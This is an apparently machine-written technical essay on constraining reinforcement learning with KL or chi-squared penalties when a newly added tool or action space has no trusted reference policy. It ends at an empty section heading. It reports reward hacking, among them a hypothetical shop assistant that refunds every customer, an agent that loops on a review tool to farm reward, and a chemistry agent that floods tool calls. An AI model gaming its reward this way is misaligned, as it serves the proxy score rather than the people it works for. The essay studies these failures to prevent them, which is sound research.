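# Constraining reinforcement learning in a new action space without a trusted reference policy

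## What a reference policy does, and when there is none

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Training does this by adjusting the policy, usually a neural network, which gives each available action a probability in each situation. The available actions make up the action space. For a language model, the actions are text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a whole answer is a long sequence of them.

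Designers can rarely write down a score for exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a score they can compute, and hope that it tracks the true reward, the outcome they care about. To limit the damage when the two rewards diverge, they often penalize the policy for drifting from a reference policy, a fixed policy that is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty's usefulness depends on the quality of the reference policy, and a model that has just gained a new kind of action may not have an adequate one.

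Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The shop gives the model a new tool, a command that refunds money to a customer's card, and trains it to use the tool by rewarding high customer ratings. The rating is the proxy reward. The true reward is something like paying justified claims and politely refusing the rest. Training can go wrong in two ways. The first is exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the proxy rises through behavior that does not serve the true reward. For example, the model may learn that refunds earn five stars and refund everybody. The second is collapse, in which the model's outputs lose variety or valid structure. It may send the same twenty-dollar refund whatever the complaint, or write a command that the payment system cannot parse.

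Collapse can happen without exploitation, though exploitation can make it worse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy maximizes expected reward by putting all its probability on the single best output, since probability anywhere else lowers the average. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. It is fine for a task with only one right answer, such as a complaint with exactly one correct refund, but not for greetings, where the policy would answer every customer with the same sentence. Exploitation can also happen without any loss of variety. The shop's model could pay every false claim and word each friendly reply differently, and no measure of variety would detect the problem.

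### The penalty and its optimum

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. Its value depends on the order of the policies. With the trained policy as $P$ and the reference as $Q$, the penalty is large where the trained policy often takes actions that the reference almost never takes, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the trained policy gives any probability to an action that has none under the reference, the divergence is infinite.

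The training objective is then expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to justify a given amount of drift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this objective to train a language model on human judgments of its text.

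The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which takes only a few lines to derive. Multiply each action's reference probability by $\exp(r(a)/\beta)$, add up the results over all actions, and call the sum $Z$. Dividing by $Z$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms, $r(a)=\beta\left[\log\pi^*(a)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)+\log Z\right]$. Put that in place of the reward in $J$ and the reference terms cancel, leaving

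$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, in which an agent acts many times before it receives a score. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence.

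For example, suppose the frozen model pays 1% of claims that lack a receipt and refuses the rest. Paying scores one point more than refusing, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of paying by $e^{4}$, about 55, so the trained model pays roughly 36% of these claims, and its KL divergence from the frozen model is about one nat. If $\beta$ is lowered to 0.1, it pays more than 99% of them.

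The reference determines which actions are possible, because an action with zero reference probability keeps zero probability under any finite reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that if the reference gives bad outputs some probability, the optimum does too. The reference also sets how likely each action is before reward is taken into account, which provides most of the protection. If the frozen model had paid half of the claims without receipts, the same reward and the original $\beta$ of 0.25 would have produced a model that pays 98% of them.

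A reference policy also provides a way to measure drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence, 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach it. A target of 10 nats is meaningful in that setting because the reference policy produces competent English, so divergence from it roughly measures how far the text has moved from competent English.

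*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the KL term. It deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and it limits exploitation of the reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) by keeping outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues add a third purpose. Their human raters judged only style, so the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic, which means the reference policy defined part of the task. With a good reference policy, the KL term serves all three purposes, and designers have little reason to distinguish them.

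*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Young, Wells and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reference policy is "known (reliable)". A policy is known if a program can compute its probabilities, and reliable if somebody has reason to accept its behaviour. Either condition can fail in a new action space.

### A new action head with random weights

An action head is the part of a network that turns its internal state into actions of one kind. Engineers often give a new one random initial weights. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation*, describe this as common practice in robotics. They explain that a model already trained on images and language is given an action module whose weights are random or come from an unrelated modality, so the module initially encodes little about how robots move. They train by imitation rather than reinforcement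 learning, but the starting point is the same.

Such a head defines a distribution, so one can freeze it, compute the KL divergence from it and run the objective above. The penalty then keeps the policy close to whatever distribution the random initialization produced. If that distribution is close to uniform over $N$ actions, the divergence is approximately $\log N$ minus the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are), and the penalty acts as a bonus for spreading choices out. This may well help against collapse, but it carries no information about which actions are acceptable, because the reference gives a fair refund and a ruinous one similar probabilities.

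Engineers can choose the starting distribution with care, but they usually choose it to make learning easier. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large comparison of design choices on simulated robots, found that the initial policy had a surprisingly large effect on training. It recommends making the last layer's initial weights a hundred times smaller, so that actions start near zero whatever the robot observes. Smaller last-layer weights alone raised performance on a simulated humanoid by 66%. A penalty for moving away from that initial policy would favor small motor commands. Whether small commands are also safe depends on what the machine does when it receives a zero command, which a learning curve doesn't show.

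Good performance does not reveal which biases a policy has kept from its initialization. *EASE-KV* (2026) trained policies to choose among discrete settings for allocating a model's memory. One policy, which began from a neutral warm start, chose the setting 0 in 85% of cases and reached 75.5% accuracy. Another, trained from scratch, chose −4 in 81% of cases and reached 73.5%. Their accuracies differ by two points, but freezing one or the other as a reference would pull later training toward a different setting.

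### Tool calls that the model can write but nobody has checked

The shop's refund command looks like a better case. The model writes the command as ordinary text, so the frozen copy gives it a probability. That probability is meaningful because pretraining on a lot of code and documentation teaches a model roughly what a well-formed command looks like. A penalty for diverging from the frozen copy should therefore discourage malformed calls.

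The probability still measures only how likely the text is. Refunds of 20 and 2,000 dollars differ by two digits, and a language model may assign a fairly high probability to both. But they affect the shop's money differently, and the frozen copy was never trained on those effects. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the general point that neither KL divergence nor entropy alone identifies whether the likely responses are correct.

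*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the base policy, which training measures drift from, from the trusted policy, whose conduct people would accept. A language model is at best an imitation of the trusted policy. The paper's first result is that a policy can be close to an imitation without being close to what it imitates. Suppose trained staff never pay a claim without a receipt, and a model that imitates them pays such claims 1% of the time. The imitation is excellent, since the divergence of the staff from the model is about 0.01 nats. If a trained policy also pays such claims 1% of the time, its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the staff is infinite because it sometimes pays claims they would never pay.

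Their main theorem shows that after an unprecedented event, there is a policy with nearly maximal reward and only a small divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator. The bound on that divergence depends on a few description lengths, mainly the number of bits needed to specify the reward and the event. It doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the good character of the demonstrators. This is because the imitator has no data on what the demonstrators would do after such an event, so it must assign some probability to their starting to chase reward, and reinforcement learning can amplify that probability.

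The theorem seems to apply directly to the refund command, since the arrival of a tool that no demonstrator ever had is a very simple unprecedented event. But Cohen and colleagues prove it for an idealized imitator, and a real language model may carry over plenty of caution from what it has read about money. The frozen model may therefore be a decent reference for refunds. Finding out would require sampling its calls and checking what they do. Until somebody does that, the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that nobody has tested on refunds.

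### Latent vectors without a density

Both cases so far have a reference distribution, but latent reasoning may not. Some recent language models carry out intermediate reasoning steps as continuous vectors, or latent tokens, which they feed back into themselves without writing words. As Zheng and Lee explain in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), most of these models compute the next vector deterministically. Because the same input always gives the same vector, there is no probability density to put in the KL formula. How to construct a usable likelihood for such states is an open question, according to You, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*.

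One can treat a deterministic policy as a distribution with all its probability on one point. But if two such policies produce even slightly different vectors, they share no possible action, and the KL divergence between them is infinite. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (Saleh, Ghaffari et al., 2022) rules out KL for regularizing deterministic policies for this reason.

The common fix is to add noise. Saleh and colleagues note that if both policies center a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) of the same width $\sigma$ on their output vectors, the divergence becomes finite and equals the squared distance between the two vectors divided by $2\sigma^2$. But the divergence then depends on the choice of $\sigma$. For two vectors one unit apart, it is 0.5 nats if $\sigma$ is 1, 50 nats if it is 0.1 and 5,000 nats if it is 0.01. The move from one vector to the other would fall within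 Ziegler and colleagues' budget of 10 nats in the first case and exceed it in the other two, although the model's reasoning is the same in all three.

Very narrow reference distributions cause problems even before they become deterministic. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports a test using a reference policy with a sensible mean action, which achieved 60% of optimal performance, and a variance set by hand. As the variance was reduced from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL terms and gradients exploded and training became unstable. Even smaller values caused arithmetic overflow.

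Published methods for latent reasoning deal with the missing reference policy in different ways. You et al. run the network several times with random parts switched off, fit a Gaussian to the resulting vectors and use it to assign credit for correct answers. The Gaussian's width comes from the switching-off, not from any record of acceptable reasoning. Zheng and Lee leave out the KL term on purpose, so that training can find latent policies unlike the one that imitation produced. *DeepLatent* (2026), a system that reasons about images, gives its continuous actions Gaussian densities and computes their divergence from a supervised reference exactly, so continuous actions do not in themselves prevent comparison with a reference policy.

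Saleh and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which for deterministic policies is the ordinary distance between their actions. This removes the infinity. Either this change or added noise solves the engineering problem of a missing distribution, but both still need a starting point to measure from. With the random head and the refund command, nobody has vouched for the starting distribution or point. No choice of noise or metric can fix this, because somebody has to supply the knowledge of which actions are acceptable from outside.

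### Stable training and acceptable behavior

Besides the reference policy, reinforcement learning algorithms often compare the current policy with the version that generated the latest batch of data. Training keeps updating this version, while the reference stays frozen. Limiting drift from the recent version makes training steadier by keeping each update small, but it does not restrict where many small updates lead. The shop's model could go from paying 1% of false claims to paying all of them without any update exceeding the limit.

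By 2026 many developers cared more about the moving comparison. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course based on his textbook, reports that recipes for training tool-using agents increasingly drop the penalty toward a frozen reference, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He says that in long runs with many tool calls, the failure that stops training is drift from the policy that generated the data, and newer methods target that drift. In his view, developers can drop the penalty because their rewards are often verifiable, meaning that a program checks the answer, and these rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones. A program can't check a customer's star rating in this way. A shop that copied the recipe would get steadier training but lose the only term in the objective that penalized paying everybody.

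## How well a KL penalty works when the reference is good

Any new constraint for the refund tool should do at least as well as a KL penalty toward a competent reference policy. Researchers have tested this penalty on tasks built so that they know the true reward but hide it from training. In most of these tests the penalty prevents disaster, but it often leaves little room for improvement. It can also fail when the exploit is no further from the reference than the behavior the designers want.

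### Exploitation relative to a reference policy

To test whether a penalty prevents exploitation, one has to define exploitation, and a fall in true reward is not enough. Training on the negative of the true reward would also produce a fall, but nobody would call that score a proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition on the behavior of a reference policy. Take the situations and actions that the reference meets, and rescale both rewards so that over this behavior each has mean zero and standard deviation one. Call the rescaled true reward $Z$ and the rescaled proxy $\tilde Z$. The score counts as a proxy if

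$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\tilde Z\,Z]=r>0,$$

that is, if the two rewards are positively correlated on the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does.

One of their test tasks simulates cars merging onto a highway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. When cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained only on speed learns to park a car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely while the cars behind the parked one wait forever. Human drivers almost never block the ramp this way, so the correlation measured on their driving carried no information about what happens when a car does.

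The definition of reward hacking is stricter when the reference is better. Suppose 60% of the shop's refund claims are justified, the true reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and customers give a good rating whenever they are paid. A reference that flips a coin decides half the claims correctly. The rating and the true reward have a correlation of 0.2 over its decisions, so the rating qualifies as a proxy. A policy that pays everybody decides 60% of claims correctly, more than the reference does, so by the definition it has not hacked the reward, even though it pays every false claim. If the reference instead judges 95% of both justified and false claims correctly, the rating still qualifies as a proxy, with a correlation of about 0.09, but paying everybody counts as hacking because accuracy falls from 95% to 60%.

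Each reference that Laidlaw and colleagues used contlains knowledge about good behavior that a new action head with random weights lacks. Their traffic reference imitates a standard model of human driving. For a simulated diabetes patient, the reference imitates an insulin controller that the simulator's designers had tuned, and for a simulated pandemic, it imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. The chat reference had already learned from example answers. In a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, they trained the reference on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random.

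### Chi-squared and occupancy penalties

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, because small changes in action can add up to large changes in the situations a policy reaches. Suppose the reference leaves a good state for a bad one with a 1% chance at each step, and the trained policy does so with a 2% chance. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.004 nats. Yet if each step counts 1% less than the one before, the time spent in the good state falls by a third. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

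They use a construction of this kind to prove that, for KL and a broad family of related divergences, however one scales the penalty on action probabilities, some task has a policy that raises the penalized score and lowers the true reward.

They also propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a\frac{P(a)^2}{Q(a)}-1,$$

and penalizing its square root. This penalty grows much faster for actions that the reference rarely takes. If the reference pays 1% of false claims and the trained policy pays all of them, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the root of chi-squared is about 10. If the reference pays only 0.1%, KL rises to 6.9 nats, while the root of chi-squared more than triples to about 32.

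With both changes, the penalty comes with a guarantee. Under the reference, the quantity $\tilde Z-rZ$ has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the average of any quantity can move when one distribution replaces another: by at most its standard deviation under the old distribution times the root of the chi-squared divergence. The proxy's gain can therefore exceed $r$ times the true reward's gain by only a limited amount, and rearranging gives

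$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Z]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right),$$

where $\mu$ stands for an occupancy measure. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved on the reference. The policy that pays everybody passes this test against the coin. Its proxy gain is 1, its chi-squared divergence is also 1, and the bound certifies an improvement of at least 0.1 standard deviations. That is correct, since paying everybody really is better than flipping a coin.

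The guarantee has a condition that matters for new actions: it covers only policies that never take an action the reference never takes in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if every improvement requires such an action, the bound cannot show any improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe the same gap in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, where they note that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for those actions. If the reference never issues refunds, this includes every use of the refund tool.

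### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy reward in all five tasks, applying KL and chi-squared penalties to action probabilities and to occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at each method's best penalty weight. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat model | Tomato gridworld |
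|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
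| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the proxy did severe damage everywhere. The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented nearly all of it. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, however, it produced policies that were hardly different from the reference in true reward, so the training had achieved almost nothing. Occupancy penalties did better in all four tasks where the researchers tried them, and in the glucose task they closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task even they closed little of it. (In the gridworld, chi-squared on occupancy scored above training on the true reward, which probably means that the true-reward run had not found the best policy.)

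Whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared mattered less than whether it applied to actions or occupancy. The chat model was a partial exception, because KL was less reliable there. When a separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference's, the five chi-squared runs each won between 52% and 54% of the time. One of the five KL runs, at the weight that worked best overall, won only 12% of the time because of reward hacking.

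These results overstate how well every method works, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the weights. A developer who knew the true reward well enough to do that could train on it. The right weight can also be hard to find. In the traffic task, a chi-squared penalty on actions with a weight of 0.00004 gave a true reward of −50.84, close to the result with no penalty, while a weight of 0.0001 gave −1.29. Occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

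Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the trained policy's behavior from the reference's. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times in each round of training, so it underestimated the divergence and policies still visited situations and actions that the reference never reached. Training the discriminator longer reduced these visits considerably. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues say it may have missed rare events.

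Their own method trains the policy to do well under the worst of all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy on the reference's behavior, rather than trusting the proxy itself. The resulting objective is again a proxy reward minus a chi-squared term. The policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the original method, and their true rewards were competitive. The researchers could choose $r$ using the worst-case reward, without seeing the true reward. But nobody has a principled way to find the real $r$, and the guarantee still requires the policy to stay where the reference goes.

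### Whether a suitable penalty weight exists

Tuning the penalty weight can only help if some weight ranks the desired policy first. Suppose the shop's frozen model averages 3 stars, the policy the shop wants would average 4 at a divergence of 2 from the frozen model, and a policy that pays everybody would average 5. The desired policy scores above the frozen model only if the weight is below 0.5, because one extra star has to outweigh a divergence of 2. If the policy that pays everybody has a divergence of 6, it scores below the desired policy at any weight above 0.25, so weights between 0.25 and 0.5 work. If its divergence is only 3, the weight would have to exceed 1, so no weight meets both requirements. More generally, no positive weight can rank the desired policy first when an exploit earns a higher proxy reward and is no further from the frozen model.

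Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable weight exists in four gridworlds. Each world has an exploit: in Box Moving, for example, a button gives a spurious bonus, and in Rocks and Diamonds a switch makes worthless rocks earn ten times as much reward as diamonds. For each of ten seeds, they trained a safe policy in a version of the world without the exploit and froze it as the reference. They trained a second policy on the observed reward, which learned to hack, and a third on the true reward. They then measured each policy's observed reward and its occupancy divergence from the frozen policy, and checked whether any positive weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the frozen policy and the one that hacks.

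They did this for two ways of turning the learned action values into probabilities. One was a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probability. The other took the highest-valued action, except that 5% of the time it chose at random. The table shows for how many of the ten seeds at least one weight worked.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
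|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Root chi-squared | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action, 5% random | Root chi-squared | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Best action, 5% random | KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases, none of them in Rocks and Diamonds. The counts for Box Moving and Absent Supervisor depend heavily on how the policies choose actions, so they reflect these particular policies more than the gridworlds in general.

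The test is also limited because Opryshko and colleagues, who propose a rival method, ranked three finished policies and trained none with the penalty. Penalized training could find a fourth policy, between the frozen one and the desired one, that improves on the frozen policy without hacking. But the test does show that the penalty would often fail to select the best policy even if training found it.

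This seems to conflict with the good results of occupancy penalties in the other tomato gridworld. The reference policies probably explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues started from a nearly optimal policy with some random actions mixed in, so the desired policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues started from a policy trained in a different version of the world. A shop with a new tool is in the less favorable position, because if the frozen model rarely issues refunds, even issuing them correctly is a large departure from it.

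### A case where the penalty preserves errors

A reference can also contain some of the behavior that designers want to remove. By the formula for the optimal policy, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference. So if a faulty checker accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, the wrong answer's share of their combined probability stays the same as in the reference, whatever the weight of the KL penalty.

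*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that actual training can do better than this optimum. Its experiment uses a language model with 101,706 parameters that answers 64 multiplication problems with two-digit strings, so the researchers can compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct product and one designated wrong string. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong strings made up about 13% of the probability on accepted answers.

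When each wrong string was acceptable for only one problem, training without a KL penalty cut the wrong share to about 2.5%. The other 63 problems rejected the string, so training on them made it less likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, the string also became less likely on the one problem that accepted it. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 returned the wrong share to its starting value and lowered true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The wrong strings explain only part of this drop, since a model that gave only accepted answers, in their original proportions, would have had an accuracy of about 0.87. The rest comes from probability that the stronger penalty left on rejected answers.

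Training suppresses wrong strings only under certain conditions, which designers may not know. At the two largest learning rates, training amplified even a wrong string that only one problem accepted. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, a moderately higher learning rate raised the wrong share by 60 percentage points. In such a run, a pull back toward the reference would help. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach. The model is tiny and its errors were planted, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models. The fixed odds at the optimum follow from the formula, so they hold for large models too.

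### A small early penalty against collapse

Evidence that a KL penalty helps prevent collapse comes from a model that learned to use tools. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions by writing SQL database queries. The model could run trial queries, inspect columns and search stored values before giving a final query, and most of its reward depended on whether that query returned the correct result.

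One run of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, used no KL penalty. A second used a penalty weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, mostly within the first 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, the model kept learning past step 100, and its final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher. The penalty slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it, and its effect lasted after it was removed at step 80.

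The run provides little evidence about exploitation, because comparing a query's result with the correct one leaves much less room for exploitation than a customer's rating does, and the tools could only read the database. The reference was also fairly competent with the tools from the start, which a random action head would not have been. Before any reinforcement learning, giving the larger 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma access to the tools raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 71.7%.

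Developers have reached different conclusions about the penalty. Kakkar and colleagues keep it briefly, to preserve exploration. Mistral removed it entirely when training its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) explains that the policy moved far from the reference anyway, and that keeping a copy of the reference in memory did not justify the compute it used. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also leave the penalty out, as does Zheng and Lee's method for latent reasoning, while *DeepLatent* keeps a supervised reference.

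Mistral's first reason is weaker than it sounds. If a policy drifts far despite a penalty, the penalty's weight may be too low, and the drift may or may not be harmful. Mistral's drift was probably harmless, because programs checked the model's mathematics and code. Mistral also guarded against collapse by loosening the limit on how much one update could raise the probability of unlikely tokens. Neither fact helps a team that trains on star ratings.

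### Wording and plans

A more basic objection to the KL penalty for language models is that the divergence adds up over tokens, and most tokens in an answer concern its wording, while only a few decide what the model will do. A penalty strong enough to keep the shop's replies in natural English might therefore do little to stop the model from writing a fluent, courteous message that ends in an unjustified refund.

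The total KL divergence covers plans as well as wording. Only one sequence of tokens produces any given text, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL divergence summed over tokens equals the divergence between occupancy measures. Grouping the possible texts, for example into those that pay a claim and those that refuse it, can never increase the divergence. So if the reference pays 1% of false claims and the trained model pays all of them, the total must be at least 4.6 nats, whatever wording the model uses.

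The reply is correct, but 4.6 nats is small. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their model 10 nats to make its text cheerful. A 300-token response that differs from the reference by 0.03 nats per token diverges by 9 nats in total, so a mild change of tone can incur about twice the penalty of paying every false claim. The penalty does restrict plans, but its size depends on how unlikely a plan was under the reference, not on how much damage the plan does.

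Tools make this mismatch worse. The proof of equality assumes that the environment is deterministic and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. But customers are unpredictable, and many different conversations can leave the shop's accounts in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect penalties on actions and on occupancy to differ as models use tools. Part of the reply still holds. Customers and payment systems respond to a given message in the same way whichever policy wrote it, so the divergence summed over a whole conversation still limits how much the probabilities of its outcomes can change.

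But some outcomes continue after the action that caused them. Suppose one of the model's commands sets the shop's refund rule, and the frozen model would switch it to "always pay" in 1% of cases. A trained model that always does so adds 4.6 nats to its divergence once, then gets good ratings for as long as the rule stays in place. An occupancy penalty would also count the time the shop spends under the new rule.

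## Collapse and exploitation in newly added tools and modalities

Developers who add a tool or a new kind of reasoning step rarely have a tested reference policy for it, and several have trained with a weak KL penalty or none. Some of these runs failed badly. The weak or missing penalty is a plausible cause, but the rewards often had faults too. Separating the two causes takes one experiment that strengthens or adds the penalty and leaves the reward unchanged, and another that repairs the reward and leaves the penalty as it was.

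The main runs described here used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each prompt, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt $k$ earns a reward $R_k$. Training then computes an advantage,

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A clip limits how far each update can move the policy.

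### A slide-making agent that only reviewed

In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make business presentations with 14 tools for searching the web, writing outlines, creating and editing slides, and reviewing and finalizing the deck. A quality score combined six measures, such as whether the slides display properly and whether a language model can guess the brief from the slides alone. The reward for each step was the resulting change in this score, plus 0.01 if the command succeeded. The KL weight was zero, so the clip was the only constraint.

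After 200 training steps the agent finished 95.8% of 48 presentations, up from 70.8% before training, and average quality rose from 0.544 to 0.724. After 300 steps it finished none. By step 1,000 it spent all 35 turns calling the review tool and made no slides. That tool returns success whatever state the deck is in, so every call earned a reward of 0.01 without risk, or 0.35 over the episode. Creating a slide could fail, and each failed command carried a penalty of 1 point.

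The average training reward rose throughout, from −0.95 in the first 50 steps to −0.66 just before the good checkpoint and about −0.1 after step 500, so anyone watching only that curve would have thought the agent was still improving.

Finishing the deck would have earned more reward than staying in the loop. Over a whole episode the quality changes add up to the final quality, so a deck of quality 0.72 finished in 22 turns would earn about 1.0, including a bonus of 0.1 for finalizing. The agent probably stayed in the loop because it had stopped trying anything else. Kumar and Arunachalam used groups of two attempts, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ. A difference of 0.01 therefore pushes the policy as hard as a difference of 1. Once both attempts only review the deck, their rewards are equal and both advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the policy out of the loop.

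Kumar and Arunachalam blame the missing KL penalty, the 0.01 bonus and the small groups, and conclude that long runs need a penalty, but they report no run with a penalty and none with a repaired reward. A penalty would probably have helped, because the original model was a fairly competent reference. If that model called the review tool on one turn in twenty, a policy that always calls it would diverge by 3 nats per turn, or 105 nats over 35 turns. Even with a KL weight of 0.01, the penalty would be 1.05, far more than the loop earned. Removing the bonus might not have been enough, because a review call that earns nothing is still better than a command that may lose a point.

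### A chemistry agent that called too many tools

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, repaired a reward and compared the results. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions by chaining tool calls, for example looking up a compound's database number and using it to find the molecular weight. Each question came with a key listing the calls that solve it, 3.15 on average. The team normally began with a supervised warm-up, in which the model copies worked examples, but omitted it from this comparison so that only the reward would shape the policy. They describe clipping but no KL penalty.

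The first reward was recall, the share of calls in the answer key that the model made with the right arguments. It did not penalize extra calls. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, half of them to tools it had already used. It found 98% of the right tools, but in 97% of episodes it used up its budget without giving an answer.

The second reward also counted precision, the share of the model's calls that were in the key. It combined precision and recall as an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model that makes all three correct calls and fifteen useless ones has a recall of 1, a precision of one sixth and an F1 score of 0.29. Under this reward, the model made 3.06 calls per question and every episode ended with an answer. Two other rewards with a precision term worked about as well.

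Fixing the reward was therefore enough, without a warm-up or a penalty for diverging from a reference model. Such a penalty might also have been enough, but the team reports no recall-only run with a penalty or a warm-up. Before training, 85% of Qwen's tool choices were correct, so penalizing divergence from the untrained model would have discouraged the flood of calls. The penalty would have been less useful for Llama-3.1-8B, which the team also trained. Only 37% of that model's tool choices were correct before training, so it was already making many useless calls.

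The repaired reward still did not score the final answer. When Dariani and colleagues used it to train Llama after a warm-up, the F1 score for tool choice rose from 94.8 to 95.9, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. If the warmed-up model is the reference, this counts as mild reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The fall amounts to 11 answers out of 200, so chance may explain some of it. The other two models the team trained improved by about three points.

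### A video agent that stopped using its tool

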